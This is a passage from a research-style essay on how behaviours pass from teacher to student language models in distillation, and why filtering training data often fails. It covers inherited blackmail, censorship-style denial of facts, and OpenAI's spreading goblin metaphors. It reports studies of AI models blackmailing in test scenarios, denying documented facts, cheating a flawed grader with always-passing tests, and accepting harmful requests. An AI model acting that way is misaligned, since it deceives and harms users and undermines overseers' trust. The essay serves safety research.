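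Olmo itself almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so it may avoid blackmail only because it is not capable enough. The same explanation does not work for Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's answers. That model noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students did, and when it did notice, it was the least likely of all the models to take it.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Google's prompts with Olmo's, but after that it barely depended on the source of the answers. After training on the same data, Gemini's base model also showed clearly more negative emotion than Olmo's, so pretraining seems to contribute. The rest might come from conversations in Google's own data that provoke frustration, or from a lack of examples showing how to take criticism, but the team did not pursue the question.

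### Deleting prompts and replacing answers

The team next mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random. Doubt about the date rose steadily with the share of Gemini's answers. The results for blackmail were noisier, and it seemed to require fewer of Gemini's answers.

The team then looked for groups of prompts responsible for these habits. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and for 540, one of the answers involved role-play. The student doubted the date when Gemini answered only the date prompts and Olmo answered the rest, but not when the team swapped the two models. Role-play prompts had the same effect on blackmail, which the team attributes to Gemini's readiness to play a part. So about 5% to 7% of the answers could determine whether the student had a habit.

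Deleting those same prompts had almost no effect. A student trained on Gemini's answers to everything except role-play prompts still blackmailed, and one trained only on Gemini's answers to prompts that didn't mention a date still doubted the date.

A simple formula can reproduce this pattern. Suppose each of Gemini's answers pushes the student a little towards blackmail, each of Olmo's pushes it equally far away, and role-play answers push much harder than others. Let $r$ be the number of role-play prompts with Gemini's answers minus the number with Olmo's, and let $o$ be the same difference for all other prompts. If $P$ is the probability that the student blackmails, let

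$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = 0.01\,r + 0.0003\,o.$$

With 540 role-play prompts and 9,460 others, the formula gives:

| Role-play prompts | Other prompts | Log-odds | Probability of blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Gemini's answers | 8.2 | over 99.9% |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | 2.8 | 94% |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | −2.6 | 7% |
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | 2.6 | 93% |
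| Deleted | Olmo's answers | −2.8 | 6% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, role-play answers supply about two thirds of the total push. Deleting them changes little because the remaining answers push in the same direction, whereas replacing them adds a push the other way. The formula therefore explains how a group of prompts can determine the outcome even though deleting it has no effect. It is too simple in at least one respect, because it predicts an abrupt change near an even mixture of answers, but date doubt rose steadily.

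Blackmail was also easier to induce than date doubt. Nearly every group of Gemini answers the team tried affected blackmail, while only the group that mentioned dates affected date doubt. One of the groups that affected blackmail consisted of 89 answers to prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the mixture.

### A replication across model families

In July 2026 an independent researcher repeated the main steps with openly available models. In each experiment, a teacher model answered 20,000 prompts drawn from the same mixture as Olmo's fine-tuning data, and a student from another model family was trained on the answers. For blackmail, the researcher trained NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super on answers from Google's Gemma 4 31B. For the other main experiment, on Chinese censorship, the researcher trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which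 often denied documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre.

| | Blackmail | Documented facts denied |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | about 100% | about 44% |
| Student before training | 4.7% | about 1% |
| Student after deletion of the relevant answers | 26.2% | about 35% |
| Student with another model's answers to relevant prompts | 8.7% | about 5% |

The blackmail rate was 25.8% without any deletion, so removing the 844 role-play prompts did not lower it. Replacement answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmails 2% of the time, removed most of the increase, but the student still blackmailed about four times as often as Qwen3.5-9B.

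The filter for Chinese topics removed only four of 20,000 answers. The student had therefore learned to deny facts about China from text that hardly mentioned China. The researcher then added 660 prompts about the country, which made up about 3% of the enlarged training set. The denial rate fell to about 5% when an honest model answered these prompts and rose to 48% when Qwen answered them.

Negative emotion passed from Gemma 3 27B to the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, although in a much milder form. When every answer with even the faintest negative emotion was deleted from the training data, the student still averaged 0.68 out of 10 for negative emotion. With a stricter filter that deleted nearly twice as many answers, it averaged 0.63. Both scores were higher than that of a student trained on a Llama model's answers. This seems to conflict with the Gemini study, where the teacher hardly affected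 the student's negative emotion. Gemini's base model may already have had a strong tendency toward negative emotion, which could have hidden the teacher's effect.

Some transfers failed. Qwen3.5-9B's base model learned almost no blackmail from Gemma 4 (0% to 1%), and Llama 3.2 3B reached at most 3%. The Llama student was probably too weak for the test, since nearly half its responses in one version broke down into gibberish or stray formatting. The Qwen failure is harder to explain, because that student engaged with the scenario. The researcher also could not find doubt about the date in any of the teachers, but Gemini 3 Flash showed none on the same 64 prompts either, so the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect it.

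*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) warns in its review of earlier work that fine-tuning on harmless data can by itself weaken a model's safety training. Nemotron already had safety training, so this could explain some of its blackmail. It probably doesn't explain most of the blackmail, because the student trained with replaced role-play answers went through almost the same fine-tuning and had a blackmail rate of only 8.7%.

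The researcher did not claim to know what carried the habits. The filters may have missed subtle associations, just as a search for references to London might miss answers about rain. Early follow-up work also suggested that general political content might have contributed to the denials about China.

### Traces that filters miss

Filtering may have failed because it deleted only the obvious examples and left milder ones. This is the simplest explanation, and none of the experiments rules it out. In the negative-emotion experiment, nearly all the extra answers that the stricter filter caught scored 1 or 2 out of 10, so many more may have been too mild to catch.

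Training data can contain clues to its effects that people overlook. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary questions and answers but change a model's behaviour in one of eight ways, such as making it resist being shut down. When machine learning researchers read examples from 64 datasets and tried to predict the effect, they were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%, so such a model might also filter training data better than people do. However, the search was designed to favour datasets whose effects automated judges failed to predict, so the effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict.

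*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) examined one kind of clue, the teacher's style. Its students acquired unsafe habits from filtered records of a teacher working as an agent. The teacher wrote much shorter plans than the original model, so a simple word count could always distinguish their records. But control teachers wrote in the same terse style, and their students behaved almost normally in the multi-step tests. The paper suggests that there may be no particular passage that carries the habits, because training on any of the teacher's text could move the student towards the teacher as a whole.

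Strict subliminal learning does not fit these results well, because Gemini 3 Flash picked up the habits from models with different starting weights, and the replication also crossed model families. Associations common to many models could still pass on a trait, but such associations are much closer to the mild traces that a filter misses.

### Inferring a whole character

Under another explanation, the persona selection model, a language model learns many characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning narrows down which of them the assistant is. If the teacher's answers fit a character who would also blackmail, the student may take on that character even though none of those answers involve blackmail.

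In one version of this idea, the student learns from the data that it is Gemini and then adopts the traits associated with Gemini in its pretraining text. If so, the three habits should rise and fall together, but they responded differently to changes in prompts and teachers. The replication tested the idea more directly by deleting every Gemma 3 answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or a related name. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma, but its negative emotion did not decrease.

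*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a small agentic model trained on the outputs of a larger one, Muse Spark. The paper reports that the developers excluded any record that revealed the teacher's identity, to avoid passing on "unintended identity behavior". The Gemma result suggests that such a filter can stop a student from giving the wrong name while leaving the other traits it inherits unchanged.

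The student might instead infer a character from the general manner of the answers, without naming it. This would explain why deletion fails, since thousands of other answers are still evidence of the same character. It would also explain why random mixtures had a gradual effect, which Google DeepMind counts as mild evidence for this view. But mild traces would produce almost the same results. In the formula above, the small effect of each ordinary answer could come from evidence about a character or from a faint example of the habit, and replacing answers does not show which.

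### Gaps filled from pretraining

If the fine-tuning data do not determine how a model should act in some situation, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. This cannot be the main cause of date doubt or blackmail, because Gemini 3 Flash lost both habits when only the answers changed. It remains a good candidate explanation for negative emotion.

In a separate project, researchers found the same kind of fallback in Olmo 3's ordinary assistant habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue. They ranked about 25,000 fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on each habit, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Training on programming problems alone brought out many of the same habits. The researchers' best guess was that fine-tuning had moved the model into an assistant role it had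 already learned, so no small group of examples was responsible.

The filters did work when a behaviour had a single known source. In a test where half the data was bad financial advice, a model acting as judge found nearly all of it, and deleting those examples cut the rate of harmful answers from 19% to zero. Refusing harmful requests was also fairly easy to filter out. Filtering therefore seems to work better for behaviour learned from a distinct set of examples than for behaviour that comes with the role the model plays.

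Kindness learned from human writing could well belong to the second group. If the base model already associates a helpful assistant with kindness, fine-tuning it on programming answers might bring out some kindness even if the answers themselves show none. Deleting every kind reply from the training data would then do little to reduce the kindness of a new assistant trained from that base model. Training it on brisk replies to the same users would be much more likely to reduce it.

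### Regard for human safety in science answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) studied a trait closer to kindness. They used 22 short scenarios to train one copy of Qwen3-32B to be more willing to accept harm to people and another to be less willing. Both copies and the unmodified model then answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers trained students with different base models on the answers, keeping only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly.

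In the test, each model acted as a manager who had to choose between an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

| | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

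The case in the left-hand column resembles suppression. Training halved the teacher's concern for human safety, and students trained on its correct answers to science questions showed much of the same loss, whether they came from the same developer or a different one. This supports, across model families, the earlier inference that a teacher's text transmits its suppression. The right-hand column shows that students can also acquire greater concern for safety in this way. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher. Refusals of harmful requests did not change consistently, so the students acquired a particular way of weighing harm against results.

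Tang and Yen also traced part of the signal to divergence tokens, which made up about 2% of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers' answers. Excluding those tokens from training reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 percentage points to 9.5, and between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Excluding the same number of random positions did not reduce the gap. The tokens were ordinary words, such as "how" and "held", and each mattered only in some contexts, so a filter that searches for suspicious words would not find them.

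Having a third model paraphrase the answers didn't remove the gap either. Paraphrasing differs from the replacements in the Gemini study, where another model answered each question from scratch. A paraphrase keeps the original teacher's choices about what to include and in what order, and here it kept much of the wording too. Diluting the data worked better. When half the answers came from the unmodified teacher, the Qwen student avoided harm 47.4% of the time, about as often as when all the answers came from that teacher.

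Who writes the training material can matter even when the content stays the same. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports an experiment that taught a student concern for animal welfare using two versions of the same material, one in a teacher's words and one in the student's own. The teacher's version instilled the concern more strongly. A successor might therefore learn less kindness from rewritten kind replies than from the originals.

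### When the teacher supplies the opposite

When developers delete a teacher model's kind replies from the training data, the teacher's other answers or the base model's own tendencies can still shape how the new model responds. A related Google DeepMind experiment shows that deletion may have little effect on this kind of behaviour. The team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on generated conversations in which the assistant showed good traits, and many replies opened by validating the user's feelings. After the team deleted the conversations with these openings and trained again, the share of the model's replies that opened this way fell only from 26% to 20%.

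A teacher whose kindness is fully suppressed leaves no such gap, because when asked to console someone, it writes a brisk reply, and the student trains on that reply. This resembles the condition in which another model answered the role-play prompts. The habit mostly disappeared in that condition, even though a teacher with the habit had written about 95% of the training answers. The brisk replies might likewise overwhelm any hidden traces of kindness in the teacher's other answers.

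All the teachers in these studies openly showed the habits when the situation called for them. If developers suppressed a teacher's kindness only in conversation, its other answers might still carry traces of it, as the theorem on subliminal learning allows. By the formula above, a student trained on data that included the brisk conversations would probably be brisk, but one trained only on the teacher's code and mathematics could pick up the kindness from those traces.

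Results from the harm-accepting teacher give some reason to doubt this. It was trained on only 22 scenarios, none about science, yet students trained on its science answers still became less careful of people. Suppressing a teacher's kindness in conversation could likewise change its code and mathematics, so a student would have no kinder part of its output to learn from.

Partial suppression leaves more room for a disposition to survive. After one round of further training to prefer safer answers, students of both the harm-accepting teacher and the unmodified one avoided harm more often, but the inherited difference between them remained (52.1% against 39.3% for Qwen and 72.5% against 65.5% for Granite). A teacher that is brisk in most conversations but still kind in a few might also pass on more kindness than its average manner suggests, particularly if those few conversations matter most.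 In the censorship experiment, 660 honest answers among more than 20,000 undid nearly all of the inherited denial.

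## The spread of goblin metaphors through OpenAI's models

The Gemini experiments tracked habits in student models that researchers had trained for the purpose, whereas OpenAI has described a habit that spread through models it had released to the public. Between November 2025 and April 2026, its GPT-5 models increasingly compared things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking about* (2026) quotes one reply that recommended camera equipment "if you want filthy neon sparkle goblin mode" and another that offered "an even shorter goblin version". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the habit to a reward meant for one optional personality.

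### A reward for one personality

OpenAI first measured its models' use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words in a few replies asked them to include both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so both words may still have been very rare. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, point out that longer replies give any phrase more chances to appear, which could account for some of the rise.

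The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt told the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. Still, a third of the mentions came from replies without the personality.

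The prompt could explain why Nerdy replies were whimsical, but not why the rate of goblin metaphors kept rising from one release to the next. OpenAI therefore examined its reinforcement learning, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same problems. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers containing those words. This is a correlation, and those answers may have scored higher because they were playful in other ways. The effect on the model would be much the same, because reinforcement learning makes the whole of a high-scoring answer more probable, including words that did not raise its score.

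OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. Goblin mentions were much rarer without that prompt, but OpenAI found that during training they rose by nearly the same proportion with or without it. To take invented numbers, if the share of Nerdy replies mentioning a goblin rose from 3% to 9%, the share of ordinary replies doing so might rise from 0.04% to 0.12%.

OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to other replies. This conclusion is reasonable, but the company has not published a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so something else in the same training could have raised both rates.

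### The feedback loop

OpenAI describes a loop with five steps. Its evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

| Step | Evidence OpenAI gives |
|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the reward to do this |
| 2. Some rewarded answers contain creature words | Measured: such answers scored higher in 76.2% of datasets |
| 3. The model uses the words more often in the answers it writes during training | Measured, with and without the Nerdy prompt |
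| 4. Developers use generated answers for supervised fine-tuning | A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" |
| 5. The model trained on them uses the words more readily | Inferred |

Reward alone can make a word more common within one model. If developers fine-tune the next model on the first one's answers, the next model already uses the word more often when its own reinforcement learning begins. The reward then has more chances to reinforce the word. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, the traits that grew under continued preference training compounded in a similar way.

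GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and similar creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is the main evidence that the habit passed between models. Arena, a website where people compare models, saw these mentions increase in its own traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Arena's published chart of the GPT models' use of "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words.

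However, reused text is only one possible cause. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had traced the problem, so its reinforcement learning may still have included the faulty reward. OpenAI also does not say whether GPT-5.5 started from an earlier model's weights, how many fine-tuning examples contained creatures, or which model wrote them. The habit persisted across releases, but the case does not show how much each possible cause contributed.

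### When a habit leaves its setting

The goblin metaphors led to a controlled study of how habits spread from one prompt to another. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to show one of four behaviours, including mentioning goblins. They trained each model under one of 15 system prompts, then tested it under that prompt and others.

How far the goblin habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. After researchers trained Llama to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 60% of replies under that prompt and 51% under others. After training under a prompt called Playful Mentor, the gap was about 62 percentage points, so the habit was mostly limited to that prompt.

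Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how close each prompt is to the model's default persona, the way it behaves with no special instructions. They measured this by averaging the model's activations over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and comparing the averages with those under the default prompt. The further a prompt was from the default, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

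On this account, a habit trained under a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy should have spread only a little. Two other results from the study suggest why OpenAI's models may have behaved differently. The first is that when the researchers gave a model goblin training under the default prompt and then repeated it under another prompt, the gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Much of that drop is unsurprising, since the earlier round had already taught the habit under the default prompt. But the same early goblin training also made sycophancy spread more widely when it was later taught under other prompts, cutting its gap from 20.7 points to 7.4. If OpenAI mixed goblin-filled answers into ordinary fine-tuning data, that could have helped later personality training affect the whole model.

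The second result comes from reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used but the goblin experiments did not. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader that the model could satisfy by writing a test that always passed. After training, the model cheated in 50% of answers under the training prompt, 42% with no system prompt and 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating. The untrained model never cheated. Rewarding cheating in one setting therefore produced it at similar rates in the others, as OpenAI's tracking suggests happened with goblin metaphors.

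The researchers also prevented most of the spread. While training a model under one prompt, they penalised any change in its answers under the default prompt, measured by KL divergence. Without the penalty, Qwen trained to mention goblins under a helpful-assistant prompt also mentioned them in 39% of replies under other prompts. With the penalty, that rate fell to 4.5%, while Qwen still mentioned goblins in 61% of replies under the helpful-assistant prompt. A developer could use the same method to prevent training for one product from weakening a good disposition elsewhere.

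### Four remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which changed the prompts people used but not the model. The model would therefore have kept mentioning goblins at the same rate in replies without that personality. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at that rate too, total mentions would fall by about 66%. OpenAI's chart shows a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking at that time, which the company attributes to the retirement.

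The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. These measures affect only models trained afterwards. Without the reward, training no longer reinforces the habit, but a model that already has it may keep it. Filtering is easier for a verbal tic than for blackmail or distress, because a program can search for the word. Choosing the words is harder. OpenAI's investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter might also leave the playful manner that produced the creatures, much as deleting the obvious examples left Gemini's habits in place.

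These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI instead added a line to Codex's standing instructions to the model. The line, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 28 April, prohibits talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes it as a workaround.

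An instruction like this suppresses a habit during use but does not change the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature metaphors back. People who use GPT-5.5 through other software do not get the instruction at all. Gizmodo describes chat logs in which at least one agent running on GPT-5.5 used "goblin" in its messages several times in a day.

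Nobody has published figures on how well the line works, but Zhao and colleagues tested an instruction against a much more serious tendency. They trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced this to 26%, whereas the original model accepted none under the same prompt. When the researchers removed the prompt, the trained model accepted every request again.

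### How the habit escaped a simple test

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tested whether simple prompts would lead the models to answer "goblin". One prompt asked for a creature beginning with G, and another for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n". GPT-5.5 never answered "goblin" in ten attempts at either prompt, with or without the Codex instructions. Without those instructions, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times to the first prompt and eight times to the second. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* treats this as evidence against the idea that training on human feedback caused the habit of mentioning goblins, and leans towards the view that coding personas sometimes bring it out. Soon afterwards, OpenAI published its own account and attributed the habit to a training reward.

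The test was probably a poor way to detect the habit. GPT-5.5 habitually used goblins as metaphors, which gives it no particular reason to name one when asked for an animal. The author also set the models to reason at length, and Techflie reports that Arena found the increase most noticeable outside high-thinking mode. If a plausible test could miss a habit this conspicuous, a few failed attempts to elicit kindness would be weak evidence that a model had lost it.

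The Codex instructions may have affected more than GPT-5.5's word choice. When asked whether goblins were good or bad, the model answered "bad" all ten times without the instructions and "good" all ten times with them. The Codex prompt contains many other directions, so the line about creatures may not have caused the difference.

### Models after GPT-5.5

OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, according to its system card *GPT-5.6* (2026). The successors should have been the first real test of removing the reward and filtering the data, but no one appears to have published a count of goblin mentions in their replies. Wu and colleagues reviewed evidence up to 1 October 2026 on verbal tics in models including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. For OpenAI's newest models, they found stated goals, selected examples of better writing and mixed impressions from users, but no measured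 rate of tics in general.

Later models that use few goblin metaphors may have lost the tendency, or they may still have it while an instruction or later training keeps it from showing. Wu and colleagues warn that lists of banned words can change a model's vocabulary without changing its judgements. To find out whether the tendency remains, researchers would need to remove any such instructions and then use a relearning test to compare the model with one that never had the tendency.

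### Kindness in the same loop

The models probably picked up goblin metaphors, like kindness, from people. Programmers have long blamed faults on gremlins, and a commenter on the LessWrong post quotes an early UNIX manual in which a gnome collects the characters a user types. A reward then made this minor habit of human writing conspicuous within a few releases. A faint disposition to be kind could presumably grow the same way if kind answers scored higher.

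Training favoured the goblin metaphors, but it penalises suppressed kindness or does not account for it. The earlier formula for renewal from human text covers both cases. The factor by which each generation's training multiplies a behaviour's rate, $s$, was above 1 for goblins and below 1 for suppressed kindness. The table shows the formula's results for four invented values of $s$, with $q$ again the rate at which people show the behaviour.

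| Effect of each generation's training | Rate the models eventually show, with half the data from people | With no data from people |
|---|---|---|
| Triples the rate | Keeps rising until it nears its maximum | Triples each generation |
| Raises it by half | $3q$ | Rises by half each generation |
| Leaves it alone | $q$ | Constant on average, but open to chance loss |
| Cuts it to a third | $0.2q$ | Falls by two thirds each generation |

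The loop that made goblin metaphors more common would therefore also spread briskness. Brisk answers would earn higher scores and become more common, and developers would fine-tune the next model on them. That model would then begin its own training with fewer kind answers to reinforce. Kindness need not be penalised everywhere for this to happen. Replies in the Nerdy personality were only 2.5% of ChatGPT's output, yet the habit rewarded there appears to have spread to the rest. Training that favours briskness only in a sales or coding agent could likewise make a model less considerate towards someone who is grieving, especially if the agent's prompt is close to the default.

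A disposition suppressed by an instruction can also end up suppressed by training. Suppose a company's system prompt tells a kind assistant to be brisk. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting it restores the kind manner at once. But if the company fine-tunes a successor on the brisk replies without the instruction, the successor learns to be brisk by default. This step is deliberate in DUET, the unlearning method tested on the Harry Potter books, but a company that routinely trains new models on its assistant's answers could take it without noticing.
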